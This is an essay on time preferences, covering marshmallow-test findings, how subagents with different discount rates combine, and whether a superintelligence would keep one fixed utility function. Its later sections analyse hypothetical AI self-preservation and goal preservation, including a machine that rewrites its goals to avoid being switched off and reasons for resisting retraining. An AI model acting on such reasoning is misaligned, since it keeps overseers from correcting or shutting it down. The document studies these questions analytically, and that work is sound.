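When the choice covers four or more nights, even tonight's impatient self prefers to go to bed, though it cares no more about tomorrow than before. This also explains why clear rules that allow no exceptions are easier to keep. "Just this once" separates tonight from the other nights and returns the reader to the first row. Grouping nights together works only for hyperbolic discounters. If each day's delay halved the value of everything, staying up would win by 6 to 5 on every night, and adding more nights would not change the preference. Ainslie also warns that this sort of bargaining may leave people acting against both their short-term and long-term interests, as when someone leaves a wedding early to keep a bedtime.

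So people with short-term selves can plan, but the commenter's argument about holiday homework assumed that they should. Exponential discounting keeps plans stable, but he also argued that people who discount the future later regret it, because they don't think their past self's enjoyment justified leaving them worse off now. He concluded that plans are coherent only if people give equal weight to the present and the future.

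Another commenter found the mistake in the homework argument, which is that the regret comes from discounting the future but not the past. Suppose someone halves the weight of a pleasure for each year they must wait for it, and last year they chose a pleasure worth 10 right away over one worth 15 this year. If they now count the past at full weight, they compare 10 with 15 and regret the choice. But if they extend the same weights backwards, last year counts double, so they compare 20 with 15 and are content. The homework argument then shows only that people who want stable plans need stable weights of some kind.

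Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that caring about later times is not optional, because if I will have a reason to do something later, I have a reason now to prepare for it. Someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning today, even if they don't want to. Nagel thought that people who deny this fail to see that other times are as real as the present. But the traveller presumably wants the trip already. A defender of the present-aim theory can say that this desire gives the traveller a reason to start learning, and that the boy of 13 has no similar desire.

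Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), relies more on what acting requires than on what people happen to want. She argued that, whatever the metaphysics of identity, a person has one body and must decide what to do with it. Nearly everything they could do takes time, so acting at all means counting on a later self to carry on. Michael Bratman makes a related point about plans. People can't work out every detail in advance, so they decide to go to a conference and arrange the train later. This helps only if they don't reconsider going each time they think about the train.

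These arguments answer diegocaleiro's example of an enlightened monk who needs no plans quite well, since even meditating for an hour requires a self that lasts the hour. But they support only as much unity as the activity requires. Baking bread takes a self that lasts an afternoon and raising a child takes one that lasts a couple of decades, but neither requires the baker or the parent to give equal weight to every year they might live. By Korsgaard's argument, a person devoted to the singularity is already unified over the long span, but by a project they chose, and somebody who chose shorter projects would be no less of an agent.

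### What the marshmallow studies found

Part of the case against eating the marshmallow right away was that children who did so seemed to do worse later in life. Walter Mischel and his colleagues began the original experiments at Stanford University's nursery school in the late 1960s. In the standard version, a child could ring a bell at any time and get one treat, or wait alone for up to about 15 minutes until the adult came back, and get two. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake (1990) compared waiting times with later scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Among children who could see the treats and had no advice on how to distract themselves, waiting time correlated with verbal scores at 0.42 and with mathematical scores at 0.57, but only 35 such children had scores.

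A commenter on *Rationality in the Media*, a LessWrong discussion of the test, cited a 210-point SAT advantage for the patient children. He wasn't surprised, because a new study had found that people with better cognitive skills are more patient. He noted that the advantage was therefore little evidence about causes.

Later work supports his caution. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) used data on 918 American children, with a maximum wait of seven minutes, and concentrated on those whose mothers had no college degree. Waiting longer at four and a half predicted better school achievement at 15, but the correlation was about half as large as the original. It shrank by a further two thirds when they accounted for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Jessica Sperber and colleagues (2024) followed 702 people from the same cohort to the age of 26 and found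 a correlation of 0.17 with education, but almost none of the links they tested remained significant after similar adjustments. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2020) followed up 113 of the Stanford children in their late forties and found that how long they had waited in nursery school had almost no relation to their wealth, income and similar outcomes (an average correlation of 0.02).

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on whether the adult is reliable. *A New Interpretation of the Marshmallow Test* describes an experiment by Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin (2013) with 28 children. The researcher first gave each child used crayons and promised to bring better art supplies if the child waited. After two and a half minutes, the researcher returned with the supplies for half the children and told the other half that there weren't any after all. The researcher then promised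 better stickers, and again brought them only to the first group. In the marshmallow test that followed, nine of the 14 children with a reliable adult waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the other 14. The average wait was about twelve minutes in the first group and three minutes in the second.

The second group's behaviour makes sense even for a child with perfect patience. A simple way to estimate the chance that someone will keep a promise is to add 1 to the number they have kept, add 2 to the number they have made, and divide the first result by the second. This gives 1/4 after two broken promises and 3/4 after two kept ones. Waiting breaks even at 1/2, so a perfectly patient child would wait only after the kept promises. One commenter on diegocaleiro's post recalled reading that the children of alcoholics, whose parents often break promises, have long-term trouble with both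 trust and self-discipline. Another doubted that any test could separate trust from self-discipline, since a child may learn from unreliable parents that the whole world is unreliable.

A child can also start to wait and then sensibly give up. Suppose a child is willing to wait up to 20 minutes for a second marshmallow and thinks the adult is equally likely to come back in five minutes or in an hour. The best plan is to wait five minutes and then eat if nobody has come. An observer would think the child's resolve had failed, even though the child's preferences hadn't changed.

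None of this settles which self should get its way. diegocaleiro asked why the long-lived self should be the judge, and even a perfect correlation between waiting and exam results would not answer that, because an exam at 17 matters to the long-lived self. But Kidd's experiment weakens his defence of the marshmallow eaters. If a child with a single, lasting set of preferences would eat the marshmallow whenever the adult seemed unreliable, then eating it is not evidence of a short-term self.

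## What happens when short-term and long-term preferences are combined?

Suppose an agent contains parts that want different things, as diegocaleiro thought people do. A subagent is a part of an agent that we can describe as having its own preferences. Subagents share one body and one budget, so they need a way to make joint decisions, and the obvious way is to add up their utilities.

### Adding two discounters together

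Take two subagents who enjoy exactly the same things but discount exponentially at different rates. The present-minded one has a discount factor of 0.5 per step, and the future-minded one has a factor of 0.9. If the compound agent counts them equally, the weight it puts on a reward t steps away is

D(t) = ½ × 0.5ᵗ + ½ × 0.9ᵗ

A reward one step away therefore counts 0.70 times as much as one now. Between steps 5 and 6, the weight falls only from 0.311 to 0.274, a factor of 0.88. The table shows how this affects a choice between a reward of 10 and a reward of 13 one step later.

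| Steps until the 10 | Joint factor for the next step | Value of the 10 | Value of the 13 | Future-minded subagent's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 64% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 50% |

Five steps ahead, the compound prefers to wait for the 13, but one step ahead it prefers to take the 10. The present-minded subagent would always take the 10, and the future-minded one would always wait. The reversal happens because the present-minded subagent hardly cares about distant steps, so it has little influence on plans for them, but its influence grows back to a half as the date approaches.

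*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that any weighted sum of the utilities of members with different discount factors is biased towards the present in this way. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the group's weight on utility at time t is exactly 1/(1 + t). The person who stayed up to read has these same hyperbolic weights, so their preferences could be the combined preferences of members who are each consistent over time.

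The cost can be high. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, uses the same two discount factors for an agent that either plays or works each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the subagent with the factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 to the other. Adding up the two subagents' values gives:

| Plan | Total value |
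|---|---|
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play forever | 1.00 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same four values and plays again, so it ends up with the worst plan on the list.

### Why a compromise rate fails

Perhaps some cleverer rule than adding would avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv proved that none does, given four assumptions:

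1. The members all live through the same stream of events, and each discounts it exponentially.
2. The group ranks streams by a smooth utility function of its own.
3. If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
4. The group is time-consistent in a strong sense. Putting the same event in front of two streams never changes how it ranks them, and it ignores any steps on which the streams are the same.

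If the members' discount factors all differ, every group utility function that satisfies these conditions copies the preferences of a single member. That member is a dictator, in the sense that the others' preferences make no difference.

If the two subagents compromise on a discount factor of 0.7, the group can turn down a trade that both of them want. Suppose utility rises in proportion to consumption, and somebody offers them 48 extra units now and 100 extra units in two steps, in exchange for 140 units next step. The present-minded subagent values the trade at 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 3. The future-minded one values it at 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100, which is also 3. At a factor of 0.7, the trade is worth −1, so the group would refuse it. Jackson and Yariv prove that a similar trade exists for any compromise factor between the members' own.

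Voting doesn't help either. In one of their examples, three members with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 vote on two changes to a steady income. Plan B adds 1 now, subtracts 6 at the next step and adds 6 at the step after. Plan C adds 2, subtracts 6 and adds 3 at the same steps.

| Discount factor | Steady income | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| ½ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

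One majority prefers B to the steady income, another prefers C to B, and a third majority prefers the steady income to C. These preferences form a cycle, so the member with the middle discount factor doesn't settle the matter.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about dictators when the choice is between rewards that arrive at uncertain times. In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv infer that a single decision maker made up of several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent.

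### Weights tied to the founding date

That inference is too strong. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv implicitly require the group to apply the same rule on every date, as if each date were its first. A group whose members have different preferences can't do this and also keep to its plans, unless one member dictates. But it can keep to them if its rule changes with the date.

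The weights must change in one particular way. If member i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor βᵢ, its weight after τ steps must be proportional to

wᵢ × βᵢ^τ

In the example, the two subagents start with 50% of the weight each. The present-minded one's share falls to 5% after five steps and 0.3% after ten. When the compound chooses between 10 and 13 at step 5, it values the 13 at 13 × 0.88 = 11.4 and waits for it, as it planned. The compound then satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency, because its weights are tied to dates.

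The same rule stops Pitis's procrastinator from putting off work. After one day of play, the weights on play and work become 0.5 and 0.9. Starting work is now worth 2.70 and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent works. The agent needs to remember only one extra number per objective.

The drawback is that nearly all influence passes to the most patient subagent. The present-minded subagent had no reason to object when the group was formed, because it cared very little about step 10, but it cares a great deal once step 10 arrives. Whether it then has a fair complaint depends on whether it is the same subagent that enjoyed the early steps.

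Millner and Heal give an example for each case. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends fast and Bertha saves. If the planner came back ten years later and divided what was left equally, she would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada, which most people would think unfair. In the second, a nation finds an oil field that will last for generations, and the people alive at each time decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal think it's realistic to expect each generation to apply its own weights afresh, but they don't claim that this is right.

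A short-term self in diegocaleiro's sense is more like a generation than like Ada. The self that wants to rest at step 10 did not exist at step 1, so the early pleasures can't compensate it. Ties to the founding date suit subagents that exist as long as the whole agent does, such as a lasting taste for comfort.

Pitis suggests a compromise in which the original weights fade gradually as newer preferences replace them. He tests this on the procrastinator, whose tastes now shift over the first ten steps towards enjoying an occasional day of play. If the weights never fade, it plays once and then works forever. If 10% of the original weights fades at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every tenth step. The first day's planner loses only about 3%, because it heavily discounts the later days of play.

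The evidence on how real groups behave is mixed. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of the subjects favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the strong definition. Millner and Heal object that these were one-off choices, so nobody could overturn an earlier plan. They cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), which strongly rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for the model in which couples' weights shift in the consistent way.

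### The patient household owns everything

A market can move resources to its most patient member without anyone planning it. Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society would end up divided into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none, and Robert Becker later modeled this. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramseyʼs conjecture*, proved a version for an economy with finitely many households that can't borrow. After some finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital.

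The interest rate explains the result. A household with discount factor β keeps its wealth steady when β × (1 + interest rate) = 1. That rate is about 11% per step for a factor of 0.9 and 100% for a factor of 0.5. If the patient household keeps saving whenever interest is above 11%, the rate settles at about 11%, and the impatient household spends its wealth until it has only its wages.

The result depends on the model. In *On Ramsey Equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed an economy in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), households whose impatience varies take account of each other's saving, and all of them keep some capital.

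*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) says that Jackson and Yariv's theorem leaves out trade between members because it assumes constant weights and a single stream of consumption that the members can't divide. With separate shares, the impatient member can consume more early and the patient one more late, but the impatient member then has less claim on later consumption. In Ramsey's economy, the impatient household keeps consuming only because it can't borrow against its future wages. A present-minded subagent would need a similar income that it can't sign away, such as the rest a body needs to keep working.

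### Bargaining instead of adding

In the LessWrong thread of 2011, Perplexed offered a bargain as the answer to XiXiDu's question about when anyone gets to enjoy life. He gave the example of a couple. Alice would give her whole charity budget to the ballet and Bob would give his to the Audubon Society, which protects birds. They marry and split their donations. He thought this would be irrational for a single agent, which should give everything to the better cause, but rational for two people together. (A single donor may also split a gift if it is large enough to use up the best opportunities at one charity.)

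He proposed that agents with different aims should settle joint decisions by a Nash bargain, which is the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Each agent's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility if the talks failed.

Suppose two subagents have 100 units of some resource. The present-minded one gets 1 unit of utility from each unit they spend now, and the future-minded one gets b from each unit they save. If they can't agree, the resource goes to waste. When they spend x now, the product of their gains is

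x × b(100 − x)

This is largest at x = 50, whatever b is. An equal-weight sum, x + b(100 − x), gives very different answers.

| Value of a saved unit (b) | Spent now under the sum | Spent now under the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

A larger b multiplies every product by the same amount, so it doesn't change which product is largest. The far future therefore can't outweigh the present under a bargain, however much value it holds. This is the attraction of Perplexed's proposal, but it will look like a fault to anybody who thinks a good year counts the same whoever lives it. If b is 10¹⁵, the bargain gives up 5 × 10¹⁶ units of future value for 50 units of present enjoyment. Maximizing the sum takes the size of b into account, but it requires a common scale for comparing the two subagents' utilities, which the bargain doesn't need.

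A bargain also depends on what each side can get without one. If the present-minded subagent could secure p units alone and the future-minded one could secure f, the best deal spends (100 + p − f)/2 units now. With p = 40 and f = 0, the present gets 70 units. If p is 100, the present-minded subagent keeps everything, because it has nothing to gain from a deal. This case is a problem for people, because whichever self is in charge at the moment can usually act without the others' agreement.

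Perplexed gave an answer in a second example, about three generations. The oldest can preserve something that will matter to the youngest, who are not yet born, but it has little reason of its own to do so. The middle generation has a reason to press for preservation, because the youngest will one day pay its pensions. The middle generation also has some bargaining power over the oldest, so the oldest acts as though it cared about the youngest. But the oldest won't give up all its own pleasures for them, because it preserves the thing only in return for something it enjoys.

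This works as long as each generation has something to offer the one before it. But the unborn can't promise to pay pensions, so the middle generation can only expect that they will. Over a million years, the arrangement would have to last through tens of thousands of generations, and people at the far end could easily end up with no influence. Bargaining protects the present from the far future quite reliably, but it gives the far future much less protection.

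### What Harsanyi's theorem rules out

Perplexed claimed that no composite utility function could describe such a bargain. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows how far he was right. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

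U(group) = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

The theorem leaves the weights open, but it does require them to be the same for every choice.

A Nash bargain that the subagents redo for each choice breaks this rule. Suppose they toss a fair coin that gives all 100 units to the present on heads and to the future on tails. Each subagent expects half of what it could get, so the product of their expected gains is as large as under an even split. But either result on its own gives one subagent nothing, which makes the product zero. The compound therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible results. An expected utility maximiser can't do that, because the expected utility of a toss is the average of the utilities of its two results and can't exceed both. Once the coin has landed, the compound would prefer to ignore it and bargain again.

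### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's condition that everyone uses the same probabilities matters more than it may seem. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

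An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can give them both this much.

Andrew Critch first worked out the general rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off, each judging by their own beliefs. To follow such a policy, an agent must estimate each member's expected utility using that member's beliefs. It must also multiply each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. When the members share the same beliefs,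 their relative weights don't change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

The rule gives a new reason why a compound of subagents might become less patient. Suppose the future-minded subagent thinks somebody is 90% likely to keep a promise, and the present-minded one thinks they are 10% likely to. One broken promise moves the weights from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the present-minded subagent, and a second moves them to 81:1 if the subagents gave that promise the same odds. The compound would then take the single marshmallow even if the subagents' tastes had not changed.

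A well-informed agent probably should not follow this rule. Somebody who thought red and green equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from their bet, but 20 each from sharing the cake. The bet appeals to them only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about the odds. Pitis notes that such deals leave the members worse off than necessary when the agent serving them knows more than they do, and suggests trying to unify their beliefs instead. This should be easier for subagents in one mind than for Alice and Bob, because the subagents have the same evidence.

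### Does the compound have a fixed utility function?

Subagents with short-term and long-term preferences can together act like one agent with a fixed utility function if they share their beliefs and make one binding deal at the start. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, and a Nash bargain over whole policies is Pareto-optimal. The bargain therefore sets the weights, and from then on the compound behaves as if it had always had this utility function. The patient subagent's influence grows over time, but this is consistent with a fixed utility function because the compound's ranking of whole courses of events doesn't change.

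But a compound with fixed weights loses the protection that made the bargain attractive. Suppose each subagent gets diminishing returns, so that the present-minded one values x units at √x and the future-minded one values the rest at b√(100 − x), with b = 1,000. The bargain is again an even split, and weights of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the present-minded subagent produce the same split. If b rises to 10,000 and the weights stay the same, the compound spends only about 1 unit on the present. A new Nash bargain would still spend 50, but a compound that made a new bargain whenever the stakes changed would change its utility function each time. So an agent with a fixed utility function can't guarantee that half of its resources will go to the present however high the future stakes are, unless the value it places on the future doesn't depend on those stakes.

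When the subagents disagree about the facts, the combined agent has a fixed utility function only in a technical sense. Critch and Russell show that it acts like an ordinary maximiser that believes a hidden coin toss has decided which subagent's beliefs and utilities are the real ones. Its utility function is fixed, but depends on the result of this imaginary toss as well as on what happens in the world.

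All of this assumes that the deal is binding. The present-minded subagent's influence shrinks at every step, so it will eventually want to renegotiate. If it can, the compound will again choose the 10 over the 13.

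## Would a superintelligence have one fixed utility function?

*Rationality versus Short Term Selves* ends with an idle superintelligence that has the correct goals but cares too much for its short-term selves. When somebody tells its programmers that they described the concept of a self badly, they answer that it is too late because the machine is already a singleton, a single agent in charge of everything. The only option left is to ask them to make the change very slow.

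A commenter complained that this treated a machine as if it were human. In reply, diegocaleiro asked whether the "drives" that Steve Omohundro had predicted in AI systems in 2008, such as self-preservation, would arise in the same way if the machine had a model of itself and the same layers of longer and shorter selves that people have. He allowed that its utility function might be too unlike ours for the problem to come up. The commenter granted that a faulty method of inferring people's values might return a mixture of short-term and long-term desires, but thought the resulting machine would do "weirder things" than behave like a human.

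*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody has to program Omohundro's drives into a machine, because they follow from the assumption that it acts rationally towards some goal. A machine whose parts pursue different goals may not fit that assumption. But Omohundro also gave a reason to think that a capable machine would not stay divided, and Yudkowsky later developed that argument.

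### The argument from exploitation

An agent with inconsistent preferences can spend money and gain nothing. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, which leaves it with its apple and three pence poorer. If its preferences stay the same, it will repeat the cycle, and after 99 trades it will have lost 99 pence. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent that paid one fee on Monday to postpone its pleasure and another on Tuesday to undo the swap lost money in much the same way.

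A machine that wastes resources like this is less capable than it could be. Its developers want it to be capable, and a machine that can rewrite its own program has a reason to remove the fault itself. So, the argument goes, nobody will be able to pump a superintelligence. A theorem then says that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

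- **Completeness:** given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

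Bales thinks that the argument fails at every step, though he expects a weaker version to survive. First, nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents for violating continuity. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to remove any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. Even if this looks foolish, the agent gets something it wants for its penny. An agent that would accept any present loss for the smallest increase in the probability of a good far future would violate continuity in the same way, and the threat of exploitation would give it no reason to change.

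Completeness is disputed too. Suppose a machine consists of a present-minded and a future-minded subagent, and it accepts a swap only if both gain. If the subagents disagree about two options, the machine keeps the one it has. It isn't indifferent between them, because it would still refuse to swap if the other option were slightly improved. Nobody can money-pump this machine, since every swap it accepts leaves both subagents better off, yet it has no single utility function.

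The machine has a different reason to acquire a fixed utility function. Suppose one offer gives the present-minded subagent 10 units of utility and takes 1 from the other subagent, and a second offer does the reverse. The machine refuses both because each would leave one subagent worse off, although accepting both would give each subagent 9. Both subagents therefore gain if they agree in advance to accept such offers, and the best agreements make the machine maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. I find this a better argument for a single utility function than the money pump, but it works only if the subagents can trust each other to keep the agreement.

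### Why a capable machine might stay inconsistent

Being safe from money pumps is less useful than it seems. A money pump works only if someone knows about the agent's inconsistent preferences, wants to exploit them, and owns the goods to trade. In practice, people exploit one another through lies, threats and better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences like those over the apple, banana and carrot, and that such boards survive in highly competitive markets.

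Consistency also has drawbacks. Checking every preference against every other takes a great deal of computing power, which a machine might put to better use in learning about financial markets. Removing an inconsistency can also lead to results that the machine itself considers worse. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor without the preference for C over A. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, although its maker prefers C. Bales therefore expects advanced AI to face pressure to come closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it often meets, but he doesn't expect it to become a perfect maximiser.

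Even a perfectly consistent machine could behave in almost any way. The fruit trader is consistent if it likes bananas best at the first trade, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third. The idle superintelligence could be consistent too, if its utility function ranked a day of snacks and browsing above everything else.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar objection using a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that it matters why the creature twitches. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second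 couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace's more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will only go in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the program's goal is for its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it compares the two.

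If the idle superintelligence simply likes idling, nothing pushes it to change. If its short-term selves keep overruling plans that it made for good reasons, it is wasting effort and has a reason to reform. Grace expects an agent that reforms to end up much as it started, only less conflicted, so it might still idle, just more efficiently. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to become consistent is, and notes that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

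### A consistent agent can live for today

None of the four conditions mentions time. Bales gives the example of a utility function that assigns 1 to each chess game a machine wins, whenever and wherever it wins. Suppose a machine with this function can either win ten games today or spend today acquiring computers and win 1,000 games tomorrow. A second machine has the same choice but counts only games won today.

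| Plan | Utility if all games count | Utility if only today's count |
|---|---|---|
| Play today | 10 | 10 |
| Acquire computers today | 1,000 | 0 |

The first machine acquires computers and the second plays. Both satisfy all four conditions, and nobody can money-pump either of them. The second machine would give up every game it might win tomorrow for one more win today, but it would lose nothing it values. Bales therefore treats long-term goals as a further assumption that needs its own defence.

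"Today" must mean a particular date here, because a machine that cares only about the current day, whichever day that is, doesn't have a fixed utility function. Such a machine never has a reason to make its goals consistent over time, because the benefits would always come on a later day. Its developers might have a reason to, but tying its goal to one date would work just as well as making it care about all dates.

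Developers may have other reasons to want a machine that plans ahead, and competition may favour patient machines, as it favoured the patient households in Ramsey's economy. Neither reason has to do with consistency. Grace notes that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days has no internal pressure to change. Its owner might still object to it giving up more blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays.

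### Would the machine keep its goal?

A machine could have one utility function today and a different one next year. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates the usual reason to think it would prevent this, which is that an agent is more likely to keep working for its present goals if it still has them later. Bostrom (2012) also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that, on this view, a machine would not give up making paperclips merely because it became clever enough to see that they are dull.

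The argument depends on which values the machine uses to judge the future. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* distinguished two possibilities:

Σ V₀(sₜ) and Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world on day t, V₀ represents the machine's current values, and Vₜ represents its values on day t. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for 100 days. After the first day, it can switch to wanting cakes, and it could make 20 cakes a day.

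| Choice | Judged by today's values | Judged by each day's own values |
|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 | 1,990 |

By definition, an agent with a fixed utility function judges future outcomes by its current values, so it keeps its goal and has a reason to protect that function. A machine that judges each day by the values it holds that day switches goals, and would do even better by adopting a goal that is very easy to achieve.

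A machine's reason to keep its goal isn't always decisive. Suppose people will switch the machine off tomorrow unless it divides its effort between paperclips and cakes. If it keeps its goal, it makes ten paperclips in total. If it changes itself to want both, it makes ten today and five on each of the next 99 days, for a total of 505, so the change is better by its original utility function. A machine may also have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. If the paperclip machine also valued letting its developers retrain it, and valued this more than the 990 paperclips it would lose, it would accept the switch to cakes.

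Still, the tendency may be quite general. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires even if they are picked at random.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality, and the paper claims that an agent can abandon a goal without being means-irrational.

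A critic in the LessWrong thread simplifies one of Southan and colleagues' examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she still has the goal. By the second day she no longer has it, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants when she doesn't paint. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never irrational.

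The critic answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that while Marian still has the goal, she can't yet have failed to achieve it by abandoning it, because that failure comes only after the goal is gone. The critic responds that it is irrational not to take the necessary means to a goal, whether or not the failure comes later.

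The critic has the stronger argument if Marian wants a blue wall. Her goal is then about the wall, and its colour on the second day doesn't depend on what she wants by then. Her position would be different if she wanted only to avoid failing at whatever goals she had at the time. Rhys Southan came close to this reading when he discussed another case in the thread. Ronya has a goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it, but she gives up that goal and turns down a slice the next day. One commenter counted this as a failure, but Southan didn't, because by then it was no longer her goal.

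Southan denied that the argument was only about short-sighted agents, as some commenters had thought. But how far ahead an agent looks does determine how long it has reason to protect its goal. A machine that cares only about paperclips made by Friday should guard that goal until Friday and has no reason to guard it afterwards. So we can't infer from goal preservation that a machine will take the long view.

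Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that a superintelligence would abandon its goals. He claims only that an agent could do so without being instrumentally irrational. This makes little difference for an agent that ranks whole courses of events by its present utility function, because by that ranking it should already press the button. It matters for the broader claim that any intelligent agent with a goal, however alien, must want to keep it.

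### Why assume fixed goals at all?

One commenter in the thread supposed that the assumption dates from the early 2000s, when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal into its code. He said that very few people now expect this, and that a goal will more likely emerge from a complex system that developers train.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to picturing an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer" with one overriding goal. Astronomically many sequences of steps might lead to a goal, so no agent can examine them all. A collection of values narrows the search to steps that have worked in the past. These values conflict, so the agent has to compromise or choose partly at random, while an agent obsessed with paperclips would remain stuck in a small niche.

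This counts more against a single goal than against a single utility function. A utility function can give weight to a hundred different values, and maximising it usually means compromising among them. Random choices are harder to reconcile with maximising a utility function, unless the agent is indifferent between the options. If the values come from past experience, new experience may change them, and then the function isn't fixed.

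The best argument for expecting fixed goals is based on how people are likely to build AI. Another commenter argued that AI systems will probably judge the future by their present values because people roughly do, because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't, and because current systems already seem to do so a little. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it depends on the assumption that a superintelligence will resemble minds we know.

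A machine that tries to keep its goals may also fail. Its developers can retrain it, and its goals can drift unintentionally. If it builds a more intelligent successor, it may be unable to prove that the successor will pursue the same goal, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

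## How do present AI systems weigh now against later?

Psychologists ask people to choose between early and late payments. Researchers can give the same choices to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a multiple of it later, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People whose choices follow such a curve tend to change their minds as the early payment gets close.

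GPT-4o's discount curve doesn't show that it would abandon its plans as a payment drew near. An agent that weights payments by their calendar date, rather than by how far off they are, can produce the same curve on the day of the test and still keep to every plan it makes. To find out which kind of agent GPT-4o is, researchers would have to ask it about the same two payments again when the first was nearly due.

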